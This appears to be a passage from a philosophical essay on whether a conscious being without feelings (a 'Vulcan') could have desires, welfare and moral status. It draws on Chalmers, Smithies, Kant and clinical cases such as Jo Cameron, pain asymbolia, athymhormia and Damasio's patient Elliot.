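Someone can accept all this and still deny that a whole mind could be neutral. Any player in a football match can stand still for a minute, but if all of them stood still for ninety minutes, there would be no match. Similarly, our neutral experiences might depend on others that aren't neutral. I can read a railway timetable without feeling anything, but perhaps I read it only because I look forward to getting home.

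We can test this by describing a Vulcan's life in more detail and seeing whether something goes wrong. Suppose, for example, that a Vulcan chemist is looking for a malaria treatment. She gets up early because a reaction needs checking at six. She eats because she knows she works badly when short of food. When she feels heat on her fingers, she takes her hand off the flask, since she can't do experiments with a burnt hand. She listens to a rattle in the pump and ignores the rain, because only the rattle might affect her results. When she finishes one calculation, she starts the next because her plan requires it.

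We can explain everything the chemist does here without mentioning pleasure or displeasure, but every explanation includes a goal. Neither her attention nor her actions seem to require feelings, as long as a mind can have goals without them. If it can't, she has no reason to prefer the rattle to the rain, and the description fails.

El goes into surgery with aims she formed during an ordinary emotional life, and she might keep acting on them out of habit. The chemist, however, has never had a feeling that could have given her an aim. Perhaps she was born with a tendency to investigate things and help people, as a spider is born with a tendency to build webs. That would explain how she could have goals, but not how she could understand that they are important. Brentano's theory suggests that this understanding has to come from loving and hating. If so, acts of will might be enough, since he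 counted them as a kind of love.

The step from neutral experiences to a neutral mind therefore depends on whether anything could move such a mind to act.

### Kant's doubt

Immanuel Kant thought that nothing could matter to a being without the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. In his lectures on metaphysics, which Chalmers quotes, he imagined removing this capacity from every rational being while increasing its capacity for knowledge as much as we like. These beings would know all objects, but no object would move them, and "everything would be the same to them". On Kant's view, a chemist of this kind would know that a flask was about to boil over and would leave it on the flame.

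This is an objection to Chalmers's claim that conscious beings without affect could have projects. It isn't an objection to consciousness without affect, since Kant describes beings that have it. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Kant's account of a holy will, which follows the moral law without needing to feel respect for it. If reason alone can move a will to tell the truth, it is unclear why it couldn't move one to turn off a burner.

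David Hume, too, held that motivation requires passion, though he also spoke of cool passions that may involve little feeling. Chalmers answers that we do many mundane things without any associated affect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because mundane acts can serve ends that we do have feelings about. A woman renewing her passport may feel nothing as she fills in the form, but she is doing it for a holiday that she looks forward to. A better example would be a person who wants something for its own sake and has no feelings about it. She might vote in every election because she thinks she should, though she takes no pleasure in it and wouldn't feel guilty if she stayed at home. A sceptic will suspect that she would feel a little guilt, and introspection probably couldn't settle the matter. Experiments that separate wanting from liking, which Chalmers also mentions, are more useful.

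We don't need to find a real person to show that the idea is coherent. Kant assumed that knowledge by itself never moves anybody. If he was right, the chemist might know that curing malaria is important and still be indifferent to it, much as someone can know that a joke is clever and not laugh. But we can add to her description a tendency to pursue whatever she judges important. This is consistent with Kant's view, because the tendency isn't knowledge. It isn't obviously a feeling either. Kant would have to show that only a feeling could move her to act, and his remark merely assumes it.

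Chalmers reaches a similar position by adopting Melinda Vadas's distinction between two kinds of desire. Some desires are based on affect, as when we want a meal because we will enjoy it. Others are based on a judgment that something is worth doing. Vulcans lack desires based on affect but can have desires based on judgment.

### Radio Man

One may still doubt whether a tendency to pursue something counts as a desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that made him turn on a radio whenever he saw that it was off. He wouldn't do this to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thought this state might explain why he turned on a particular radio, but that "it does not make the act sensible". The man in the example is now known as Radio Man.

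Smithies uses Radio Man to argue that Vulcans have no desires. He says that wanting something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it, even if better reasons count against it. A preference for the taste of gin, for example, is some reason to order gin. Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios, even when doing so has no downside. So he doesn't want to turn them on, although something moves him to do it. The same is true of a Vulcan who raises a family or advances science, because a more complicated urge still doesn't provide a reason to act.

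In Smithies's view, Radio Man lacks a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of a radio being on. Suppose you walk a long way in hot sun to buy a beer. You are disposed to enjoy the thought of the beer for its own sake, but not the thought of the walk, and this is why you really want the beer and not the walk. Similarly, he says, unrequited love feels bittersweet because it is pleasant to imagine that the other person loves you and unpleasant to know that they don't. He doesn't think that everybody secretly pursues their own pleasure. Parents enjoy the thought of their children doing well, but what they want is for the children to do well.

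Mogensen also argues in *Desire fulfilment and consciousness* that desire requires affect. A reader replied that this excludes much of what we would recognize as our desires, such as goals and emotionally detached moral judgments, which both Vulcans and Phenumb could have.

Chalmers thinks that Radio Man does want to turn on radios, and that this gives him some reason to do it, though not an especially good one. His more important reply is that Vulcans aren't much like Radio Man. The chemist looks for a malaria treatment because she judges that it would help people, whereas Radio Man sees nothing worthwhile about radios being on.

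Smithies answers that her judgment can't provide a reason either. If she has no grounds for it, it justifies nothing, just as Radio Man would gain no reason to turn on radios by coming to believe, without grounds, that doing so is valuable. If she does have grounds, the reason comes from them rather than from her judgment. He thinks pleasure avoids this problem because we can be pleased about something for no further reason.

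Chalmers points out that the same reasoning would raise a problem for mathematics. We justify mathematical beliefs by other beliefs, and those by still others, but nobody concludes that the chain of justification must end in a feeling of pleasure. Perhaps some beliefs need no further support, or intuitions support them, or beliefs support one another by fitting together well enough. The right answer for mathematics might also work for judgments about what is important.

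Pleasure doesn't seem to be a much better stopping point. Suppose Radio Man got a warm glow from the thought of a radio being on. We would understand him better, as we would understand Anscombe's man if he said he enjoyed the smell of the mud. But the glow would only show that he enjoyed the thought, and we could still ask what was so good about radios being on. By contrast, the chemist can tell us a great deal about why malaria is worth curing, and her reasons seem at least as good as his.

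Smithies says that the definition of a Vulcan need not be incoherent as long as some conscious experience lacks valence, which he finds plausible. He also assumes that Radio Man acts intentionally, since Radio Man wouldn't press a button that he believed would set off explosives. If Smithies's theory of desire is true, a Vulcan is a conscious being that acts without desires, but if desires don't require feelings, it has desires and no feelings. Both descriptions seem coherent, and they may well describe the same being.

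A Vulcan still has oppositions of value. The chemist thinks that a cure would be good and that faking her results would be bad, and she would choose a small success over a failure. She might love people in Aquinas's sense, by willing their good, though she wouldn't grieve if she lost them. She must lack only the felt opposition between pleasure and displeasure, and the emotions that depend on it.

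### Whether anything is good or bad for a Vulcan

The chemist judges that some things are good and others bad, but it doesn't follow that anything is good or bad for her. If a trial of her treatment fails, that is bad for the patients. She won't be disappointed, so it is less clear that the failure harms her.

Shepherd discusses a similar case from the philosopher David DeGrazia, who imagined angels that are conscious but have no feelings. They aim to do certain things simply because those things are right. DeGrazia concludes that the angels have nothing at stake, because they don't care emotionally whether they succeed. His example may make this conclusion too easy to accept, since the angels want nothing for themselves. Suppose the chemist also wants to be the one who finds the treatment, and a colleague steals the credit. Her life has gone worse in at least one respect if getting what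 we want can be good for us in itself, but not if only pleasure and pain can make a life go better or worse.

Chalmers rejects the view that only pleasure and pain matter. He appeals to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that could give people whatever experiences they liked. If two people had exactly the same experiences, but one had real friends and the other was connected to the machine, the one with real friends would seem to have the better life. This is a good argument that something other than experience can make a life better, but it doesn't show that friendship would be good for someone who could never enjoy it.

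Chalmers argues that Vulcans matter mainly by considering cases in which a runaway trolley will kill whoever is on one of two tracks. If five zombies are on one track and a conscious human is on the other, he would save the human. If the five are Vulcans, he would save them instead. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. In a choice between one Vulcan and one human, he allows that the human's prospects of joy or suffering might decide the matter, but he considers killing a Vulcan roughly as serious as killing a human.

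Smithies finds these cases intuitively compelling but doesn't trust them. He points out that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to shorten a commute. He argues that a rainforest matters because of what it means to beings who have a welfare of their own, and that Vulcans might matter in the same way. Chalmers replies that we can stipulate that a Vulcan's death affects nobody else, and he thinks killing the Vulcan would still be about as bad.

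Smithies also suggests that we are sympathetic to Vulcans partly because we imagine them as so much like us. To remove the resemblance, he describes the Blob, an alien that drifts on the ocean floor. When it sees something red it may think "That is red", but it can't move itself, it feels no pleasure or displeasure, and it is indifferent even to its own survival. We couldn't benefit the Blob by putting red things near it, and he thinks we couldn't harm it by destroying it.

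Lennon, in *The Value of Cognitive Experience*, reaches a similar conclusion about Cognitive Coma Kim, a patient whose entire conscious life consists of random numerals running through their head. Kim neither wants nor enjoys the numerals. Lennon concludes that conscious thought isn't in itself good for the thinker. He argues that it contributes to our lives by giving us far more to want and enjoy, such as friendship and intellectual achievement.

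These examples are persuasive against the idea that any consciousness is good for the being that has it, but less persuasive about Vulcans. The Blob and Kim have no feelings, but they don't pursue anything either, so we can't tell which absence explains why nothing seems good for them. The chemist does have plans, and locking her in a cellar would ruin them.

Smithies has an argument that is meant to apply to the chemist too. It starts from a principle that the philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986, now known as the resonance constraint: nothing can be good for a person unless they would find it at least somewhat compelling or attractive if they were rational and aware. Smithies adds that only attitudes that give a person reasons to act count, and that only attitudes involving a disposition to feel pleasure give such reasons. If he is right, nothing can be good for a Vulcan. But this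 addition is the same view he defended with Radio Man, so anyone who thinks the chemist has good reasons for her work can reject it, accept Railton's principle, and still hold that her success would be good for her. Chalmers is inclined to reject the principle.

### People with very little feeling

Chalmers also argues from the case of people whose greatest joy and worst misery are both mild. If they matter as much as everybody else, he asks how the tiny difference between them and Vulcans could have such huge moral significance. But if they matter only a fraction as much, it seems that real people with a narrow emotional range matter much less than people with a wide one, a view he finds monstrous.

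Smithies could say that people with faint feelings matter fully, because any capacity for feeling is enough. Moral importance would then change abruptly where feeling ends, which may seem arbitrary, though many views have an abrupt change somewhere. Chalmers, for example, is attracted to the view that full moral status requires conscious thought. On that view, a being with only the faintest conscious thoughts would have full moral status and a being with none would not, even though the two would differ very little. Chalmers's argument therefore works well against the view that a being matters in proportion to how much it can feel, but less well against the view that it must be able to feel something.

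Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, note that classical utilitarians commonly accept something like the proportional view. Philosophers in other traditions commonly accept that any being with at least a human level of conscious practical deliberation deserves at least the rights that humans have. A Vulcan would deserve no concern on the utilitarian principle but equal rights on the deliberation principle. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe the debates over whether moral status requires consciousness as "far from settled".

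The disagreement could have practical consequences if real Vulcans ever existed. Chalmers thinks that no human is one, although Jo Cameron lacks much negative affect. He considers it a serious possibility that artificial systems will be conscious before they have affect. People who believed that only affect matters could then treat these systems as tools, and might even avoid building affect into them to prevent suffering. If Chalmers is right, that could be a moral catastrophe.

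Van der Deijl defends the moral status of Vulcans without claiming that anything is currently good or bad for them. He uses "Neutrals" for conscious beings whose lives contain nothing good or bad, and leaves open whether Vulcans are among them. In his example, we can either give a robot that isn't conscious a module that would make it conscious and mostly happy, or give a Neutral a therapy that would let it have mostly happy experiences. He thinks it would be unfair to the Neutral to pass it over and create a new subject instead. There is already something it is like to be the Neutral, so the question of how good it is to be one has an answer (neither good nor bad), while the same question about the robot has none. In his view, having a level of welfare, even zero, gives a being moral status.

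The earlier distinction between water at 0°C and the number 7, which has no temperature, applies here. Smithies would presumably say that the Blob has no level of welfare, rather than a level of zero. Van der Deijl infers that the Blob has a level of welfare because it has experiences, but having experiences doesn't guarantee a place on every scale. For example, the taste of salt is an experience but has no loudness.

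His therapy example is more convincing. The Neutral could become happy and remain the same subject, which gives us a reason to help it that we don't have for the robot. But that reason seems to depend on the therapy being possible. For a Vulcan that could never acquire feelings, we would still have to decide whether its welfare was zero or it had no welfare at all.

### Shepherd's challenge to consciousness

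The philosopher Luke Roelofs looks for a position between Smithies and Chalmers. In Shepherd's account of the argument, a being has moral status only if it has interests that matter morally, those interests must be able to motivate it, and this motivation must be conscious. A Vulcan would have moral status, if Vulcans are possible, which Roelofs is unsure about. The Blob wouldn't, because nothing motivates it, and neither would a zombie, because its motives aren't conscious.

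Shepherd asks why the motivation has to be conscious. Human motives often come with pleasure or distress, and it is easy to see why those experiences matter. But a Vulcan's judgment that science is important doesn't feel good or bad. A zombie could have a judgment with the same content, make the same plans and work just as hard. Roelofs says that empathy with a zombie is always a mistake, because zombies claim to have feelings they don't have. Shepherd answers with a zombie version of a Vulcan that has no false beliefs about its inner life. It asks us to respect its goals and plans without appealing to its experiences. He finds no good reason to think that we owe empathy to the Vulcan but not to this zombie.

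Jonathan Birch suggests that a Vulcan matters because it consciously registers whether its projects succeed, though it feels neither joy nor frustration. But people consciously register many facts, such as that the sun is setting, and this doesn't usually seem valuable in itself. Shepherd thinks a more promising idea is that consciousness puts us in direct contact with things, and that direct contact with valuable things is itself valuable. But philosophers who believe in such contact often limit it to our own experiences or to things whose existence we can't doubt, and we can doubt whether a sunset or a friend's kindness is real. And a zombie, if it can know anything, could presumably know that a painting is beautiful without this kind of contact.

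So Shepherd thinks that anyone who stops requiring affect for moral status because of Vulcans has some reason to stop requiring consciousness too. Perhaps being able to understand what is valuable and plan accordingly is enough. In *Agential value*, Delon defends a similar view, on which agency is enough for a being to have a welfare and moral status, whether or not it is conscious. Vaidya and Menon (2026), in *The In(significance) of Sentience*, propose that intelligence gives a being moral standing and that sentience affects only how much standing it has. Dung (2026), in *Varieties of Sentientism About Moral Standing*, more cautiously thinks that the capacity for good or bad feelings is probably enough for moral standing, but that some forms of agency may be enough too.

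Intuitions about zombies are no more settled. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a robot begging a scientist not to dissect her child, and has no doubt that the dissection would be wrong even though neither robot is conscious. Uriah Kriegel replies that thinking one could harm a collection of metal plates is a serious confusion. Chalmers isn't sure whether it would be worse to kill one conscious chicken or a whole planet of humanlike zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, because even a small chance that zombies matter would make killing them too risky.

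Smithies agrees with Shepherd that Vulcans and zombies are hard to separate. He argues that if a tendency to pursue goals is enough to give Vulcans desires and a welfare, then zombies have them too. But he is confident that zombies have no moral status, so he concludes that Vulcans have none either. Shepherd is more willing to believe that both might matter.

It is difficult to be certain both that Vulcans matter as much as humans and that zombies don't matter at all. Unlike a zombie, a Vulcan has experiences, but by definition they never feel good or bad. Someone who thinks such experiences make all the moral difference still has to explain why.

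## What human cases show about missing feelings and motives

Chalmers knows of no human being who is a philosophical Vulcan. But some people lack some ordinary feelings or motives while the rest of their mental life continues, and their cases can show how much depends on what is missing. Most of the evidence comes from single patients or small groups, often after brain damage that destroyed several things at once.

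### A woman who hardly suffers

Jo Cameron was 65 when a surgeon replaced one of her hips. The joint had badly degenerated, but she said it didn't hurt. After the operation she rated her pain at 0 out of 10 every time the staff asked, except once, when she rated it 1. A year later she had hand surgery that patients normally find very painful, and needed nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards.

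Habib, Okorokov and colleagues attribute Cameron's condition to two genetic changes (*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, 2019). The FAAH gene produces an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common variant of this gene that weakens the enzyme. She is also missing about 8,000 letters of DNA a little further along the chromosome. Her blood contained 70 percent more anandamide than that of four people tested for comparison. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues later cut the same stretch of DNA out of one chromosome in human kidney cells, and the FAAH gene's activity fell by about half (*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, 2023).

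Her family fits this explanation. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and feel pain normally. Her son has the deletion without the weak variant, and is somewhat insensitive to pain. But this evidence comes from only one family, and anandamide levels in the blood may differ from those in the brain.

Cameron has plenty of pleasant feelings. Very hot chilli peppers give her a "pleasant glow" in the mouth, and doctors found her happy and talkative. She scored zero on standard anxiety and depression questionnaires, and said she had never panicked, even in a recent road accident. But those questionnaires cover only the previous two weeks, and many contented people score close to zero. Mikaeili and colleagues describe her fear and stress as reduced rather than absent, and Business Insider's *A 71-year-old woman who described childbirth as ‘a tickle’* similarly reports that she feels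 minimal pain rather than none.

Cameron's case bears on whether a mind could have one side of an opposition without the other. It is good evidence that a person can enjoy life without having suffered much, contrary to the idea that we appreciate good things only by comparison with bad ones. But she grew up among people who suffer normally, and she still treats some things as bad. For example, she agreed to operations on joints that didn't hurt, presumably because she wanted to use them.

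She also lacks the warning that pain gives, and has often smelled her own flesh burning before noticing that she was hurt. She frequently forgets words mid-sentence, and mice without a working FAAH gene have memory problems, so the genetic change may have affected more than her capacity to suffer.

### Feeling pain without minding it

People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say they feel pain but don't mind it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first patient in 1928. She could tell sharp from dull anywhere on her body, but she barely reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her, and she never tried to get away. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (2021) counts about 30 reported cases.

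*Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) discusses at length six stroke patients from a 1988 study by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues. The patients didn't withdraw from painful stimuli, and their emotional responses were missing or inappropriate. They also didn't react to threatening gestures and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

The simplest explanation is that the patients still have the sensation of pain but no longer find it unpleasant. That would make asymbolia a small step toward a mind that feels neither pleasure nor pain. But the loss of unpleasantness doesn't fully explain their behavior. Someone who didn't mind pain could still know that a blow can break bones, and step back from a raised fist. The Vulcan chemist takes her hand off the hot flask for a similar reason. Berthier's patients apparently didn't act on such knowledge.

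The philosopher Colin Klein suggests that asymbolic patients no longer experience pain as their own. This would help explain their indifference to threats, since people care less about a danger that doesn't seem to be theirs. Similarly, a patient with depersonalization, a sense of being detached from oneself, described bodily pain that felt "as if it were somebody else's pain". Gerrans accepts much of Klein's idea, but argues that asymbolia and depersonalization arise at different levels of the brain's model of the self. In asymbolia the damage is to the rear of the insula, a region deep inside the brain, where signals about the state of the body come together. The front of the insula is more closely associated with distress and depersonalization.

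Gerrans also describes people who had lobotomies for chronic pain. They said the pain was as strong as before but no longer troubled them. Yet they still flinched from painful things, sometimes more than before the operation. So a person can lose the distress of pain and keep the reflex to withdraw, even though Berthier's patients had lost both.

The evidence about where distress arises in the brain is weaker. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* that nobody has replicated the finding that damage to the insula causes asymbolia. Berthier tested his patients soon after their strokes, and the damage often extended into neighboring areas.

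Feinstein and colleagues studied a man they call Roger, who had lost 90 percent of his insula to a brain infection at 28. He had also lost almost all of his anterior cingulate and amygdala, two other regions that many researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain. At 55, he put his hand in water at 0°C on four days. He kept it there for an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 for 29 healthy men, and rated the pain as extremely intense and extremely unpleasant.

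Roger is one man, he was older than most of the comparison group, and his brain had 27 years to adapt. But his case shows that a person can find pain unpleasant without these regions. It doesn't show that pain must be unpleasant, because the unpleasantness may depend on something Roger still has.

It is also hard to tell whether asymbolic patients feel pain at all, or just a sharp or hot sensation. Schilder and Stengel's patient had trouble understanding speech, so we can't rely much on what she said. Someone who thinks pain is unpleasant by definition will say that these patients don't feel pain. Either way, some people seem to notice that something is happening to their bodies without being distressed by it.

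### People who stop wanting

In 1981, Dominique Laplane and colleagues in Paris described a 25-year-old businessman whose brain had been injured by a reaction to a wasp sting. He would lie awake on his bed for hours, asking nothing and taking no interest in anybody. Yet he could play bridge at a high level when someone prompted him.

Laplane and Dubois (2001) call his condition auto-activation deficit, in a paper of that name. It usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start actions. Patients do very little unprompted, but often behave normally when told what to do.

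In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004), the neurologist Michel Habib describes several patients with much the same condition, under the older name athymhormia. A retired police officer never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating. When food arrived, he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favorites. A 19-year-old woman who was left on a bench in a village square one morning was still sitting there after sunset. On another day she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she didn't follow the shade of her umbrella as it moved.

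A third patient was a university professor of 60 who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes on both sides of his brain, he could sit in front of his doctor indefinitely, waiting for the first question. He then answered briefly and sensibly. When the doctor asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. He showed no sign of boredom, anxiety or depression in more than seven years of visits.

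The professor's memory, concentration and general intellectual level were good, but he did very badly on a test in which he had to sort cards by an unstated rule. The examiner says only whether each choice is right, so one has to keep thinking of possible rules and trying them out. After 50 attempts he hadn't found the first rule. The police officer was moderately impaired on similar tests, but his other results were normal. The test may therefore require some of the initiative that these patients have lost.

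Poor reasoning doesn't seem to explain their inertia, though. Michel Habib cites a travelling salesman who developed the condition after damage to the thalamus, which is connected to the basal ganglia. His memory and abstract reasoning recovered over the following year, but he still spent his days in bed or in an armchair unless somebody urged him to move.

These patients are the nearest human examples of a mind that wants nothing, but they may still want some things. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (2020) notes that some people who can hardly start anything still talk about their goals and plans, so they know what they want but lack the drive to begin. The professor didn't talk about goals or plans. But someone who answers a question or plays a hand of bridge when asked seems to have at least some tendency to cooperate, and playing bridge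 requires preferring to win a trick rather than lose it.

The reports of empty minds are also hard to interpret. Meditators sometimes report awareness without content, but they usually seek it. A patient who says he was thinking of nothing may have had thoughts he didn't notice, or forgot because they didn't interest him. Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues woke patients with this condition during REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur. Even some who reported blank minds by day described dreams, according to Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013). Their brains could evidently still produce experiences without a prompt from another person.

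The professor said of his own behavior, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm." He ate on principle and occasionally gave lectures as a matter of routine. His case gives some support both to Chalmers, who thinks a judgment of importance can move a Vulcan, and to Kant, who doubted it. He acted on an "ought" with little apparent feeling, but he didn't do much, and old habits may explain part of what he did.

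He also differs from a Vulcan in that his doctors couldn't be sure how much he still felt, since patients with this condition may express little of the emotion they have. *Disconnecting force from money* (2008) offers some evidence that the main problem lies between seeing a reward and acting on it. In that experiment, people with the condition could vary how hard they squeezed a handle when told to, but hardly squeezed any harder for more money.

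Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, found that a patient with similar damage became more responsive to rewards on drugs that act on the brain's dopamine system. This would be surprising if he had lost the ability to want things, so it seems more likely that he still had it and the drugs made it effective again.

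### Elliot and the gambling task

Another well-known patient, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot, could start things but couldn't decide between them. Surgeons had removed a tumor from above his eyes, along with some damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio reports that Elliot's intelligence, memory and language still tested as normal or better. But at work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or subject. He lost his job, his savings and his marriage, and described all this without distress. He said subjects he once felt strongly about no longer moved him.

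When Damasio's team described social problems to Elliot, he could list possible actions and predict their consequences, but he then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio concluded that feelings normally help us choose by marking some options as good or bad before we reason about them. He called these feelings "somatic markers" because he thought they depend on reactions in the body, such as a tightening of the stomach, or on the brain's imitation of those reactions.

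Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Each card wins $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a penalty. Over ten cards, the penalties total $1,250 in each high-paying deck, for a net loss of $250, and $250 in each low-paying deck, for a net gain of $250.

In 1997 they compared ten healthy people with six patients who had damage like Elliot's. The healthy players began to sweat slightly when about to draw from the bad decks, and started to avoid those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients never developed this sweating response. Three eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly.

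Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) doubted that the healthy players had been acting on unconscious feelings. They repeated the task with healthy people and asked more detailed questions. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and some knew it before their choices showed it. Bechara and colleagues replied that their theory doesn't require the feelings to be unconscious. That is a fair reply, but the task is still weaker evidence for their theory, since ordinary conscious knowledge could explain why healthy players do well.

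The patients' poor choices may have another explanation. The bad decks begin with several large wins and no penalties, so players first learn to prefer them and then have to change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with this kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. In a review, Helen Steingroever and colleagues (2013) found that healthy players often do worse than the theory predicts and tend to prefer decks with rare penalties, even when those decks lose money.

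The gambling task is therefore weak evidence that a mind without feelings couldn't make decisions. Patients who keep choosing the $100 cards don't seem indifferent to money. Elliot's afternoons with the documents are more of a problem for the Vulcan chemist. She has a goal, but a goal rarely settles every small choice, so something has to stop her from comparing filing systems all day. A rule such as "take the first method that is good enough" might stop her. Elliot could presumably have stated such a rule, but apparently that didn't help him.

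### Wanting and liking

Motivation and pleasure are hard to separate in people because we usually enjoy getting what we want. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades separating them in rodents. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, as human babies do. Berridge measures how much an animal likes a taste by counting these reactions, and how much it wants the food by how hard it works to get it.

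In 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson reported destroying nearly all the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats wouldn't eat, and would have starved without feeding tubes. But when the researchers put sugar on their tongues, the rats licked their lips as much as other rats. In 2003, Susana Peciña and colleagues found that mice with unusually high levels of dopamine worked harder for sweet food but showed no sign of liking it more.

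Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, described a stranger result in 2013. They taught rats that a metal lever appeared before a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. After the researchers used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt, the rats rushed over to the lever the next time it appeared and nibbled it. They wanted the salt water before they could have learned that they would now like it, since it had always tasted disgusting to them.

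These experiments are good evidence that different brain mechanisms produce motivation and pleasure. Chalmers cites Berridge's distinction to support the idea that a being could have motives without affect. It helps, but what Berridge calls "wanting" is a pull toward a reward or something that signals one. That is closer to Radio Man's urge than to the chemist's judgment that malaria is worth curing. The experiments also don't show that the pull can occur in an animal that has never liked anything.

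It is also unclear whether the rats' reactions measure felt pleasure. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren showed in 1978 that rats still lick and gape after surgeons have disconnected the higher parts of the brain from the brainstem. Berridge accepts that the reactions can occur without conscious pleasure, and uses "liking" to mean a process that may or may not be conscious.

Research on people has produced mixed results. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave volunteers a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it, or a placebo, and played them music. The first drug increased their enjoyment and the second reduced it, which suggests that dopamine affects pleasure as well as motivation, at least for music. Sebastian Korb and colleagues (2020) found a pattern closer to Berridge's in 131 volunteers. Blocking either dopamine or the brain's natural opioids reduced the effort people made for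 a reward, but only blocking opioids affected their facial reactions to receiving it.

Doctors often describe anhedonia, a common symptom of depression, as an inability to feel pleasure, though Chalmers notes that some analyses put more weight on reduced motivation. In *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, depressed patients squeezed a handle harder when something had aroused pleasant or unpleasant emotions in them, but not when they could win more money. So someone who doesn't pursue rewards may still have strong feelings.

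### One scale or two

Positive and negative feelings might rise and fall independently, rather than lie on a single scale where becoming happier is the same as becoming less sad. If so, it is easier to understand how a mind could have only one kind.

Several studies seemed to support the second view, because people's ratings of positive and negative feelings were only weakly related. James Russell and James Carroll (1999) argued that the weak relation was largely due to how researchers asked the questions. One popular questionnaire measures positive feelings with words such as "excited" and negative feelings with words such as "upset", but both words describe agitated states. The opposite of excited is closer to bored, so the questionnaire doesn't compare true opposites.

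They also showed that a single scale needn't produce ratings that are perfect opposites. Suppose a feeling x can be anything from very unpleasant to very pleasant, with a bell-shaped distribution centered on 0. One question asks how happy people are, and records x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Another asks how sad they are, and records -x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. One might expect the answers to have a correlation of -1, but it is only

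-1/(π - 1) ≈ -0.47.

If happiness and sadness form a single scale, all happy people will answer 0 about sadness, however happy they are. A single scale is therefore consistent with a fairly weak correlation between the two answers, but it rules out anyone scoring above 0 on both questions at the same moment.

John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson (1994) proposed instead that separate systems evaluate what is good and what is bad about a thing. Often one becomes more active as the other becomes less active, but both can also be active together, or one can change while the other stays the same. An animal can't approach food and run away from it at once, so its behavior usually looks as if it came from a single scale even if its evaluations don't. Cacioppo and Berntson also thought the positive system is slightly more active when little is happening, which encourages animals to explore, while the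 negative system responds more strongly as a threat grows. If so, an uneventful moment would tend to be mildly pleasant rather than neutral.

Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) looked for people who felt happy and sad at once. They questioned people going to see *Life Is Beautiful*, a film in which a father uses jokes to protect his son in a concentration camp. Ten percent of those questioned beforehand said they felt both happy and sad, compared with 44 percent of those questioned afterwards. About half of the students questioned on graduation day, or on the day they moved out of their dormitories, also reported both feelings, and far fewer did on ordinary days.

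These people might have been switching quickly between happiness and sadness, so Larsen and McGraw (2011) had viewers report both feelings continuously during a scene from the film. They again found more overlap than during a neutral film. Some viewers reported feeling both at once even though they had said beforehand that this was impossible. Raul Berrios and colleagues (2015) combined 63 studies of mixed emotions and found a moderate to large average effect.

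Russell can accept that people are happy and sad at once and still defend a single scale, because he distinguishes emotions from core affect, the overall pleasantness of how one feels at a given moment. Happiness and sadness also involve thoughts about particular things, so a graduate could be happy about her degree and sad about leaving her friends, and feel only slightly pleasant overall. That seems possible, but it makes the disagreement hard to settle by asking people about their emotions. The studies give good evidence that mixed emotions are real, but weaker evidence that someone can feel pleasure and displeasure at exactly the same time.

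Jo Cameron's case doesn't settle the matter either, because she could have two systems, one of them very weak, or a single scale on which her feelings seldom go below the middle. *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism* (Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues, 2017) reports a different imbalance in people with brain damage from a homemade stimulant. Rewards influenced their decisions less than usual, but the effort required had its normal influence. The considerations for and against an action thus seem to be partly separate in decisions, whether or not they are separate in feeling.

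### Losing a feeling and never having it

None of these people was born lacking both feelings and motives. Cameron has probably been insensitive to pain all her life, but she has always had pleasures. The professor had spent decades caring intensely about his work before his strokes, and Elliot had been a good husband and businessman. When the two men answered questions sensibly, they were using knowledge they had acquired while they still cared about things. Similarly, somebody who goes deaf at 40 can still talk, but that doesn't show that a child who has never heard could learn to talk in the usual way.

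Brain damage in infancy can have very different effects from the same damage later. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had injured the same general part of the frontal lobes as Elliot, one at three months old and the other at 15 months. Like Elliot, they made disastrous decisions, but they also reasoned poorly about what people ought to do in difficult situations, which Elliot could still explain. Two cases can't prove much, and an early injury may disturb many other things as the brain develops. Still, the result suggests that Elliot's knowledge of right and wrong may have depended on feelings he had while growing up.

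The human cases are good evidence that, in a mind that has already developed, some of pain, distress, pleasure and motivation can be missing while others remain. They are much weaker evidence that a human mind could develop without any of them. They cannot show whether some other kind of mind could, because every patient started out with a human brain.

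## Thinking without wanting

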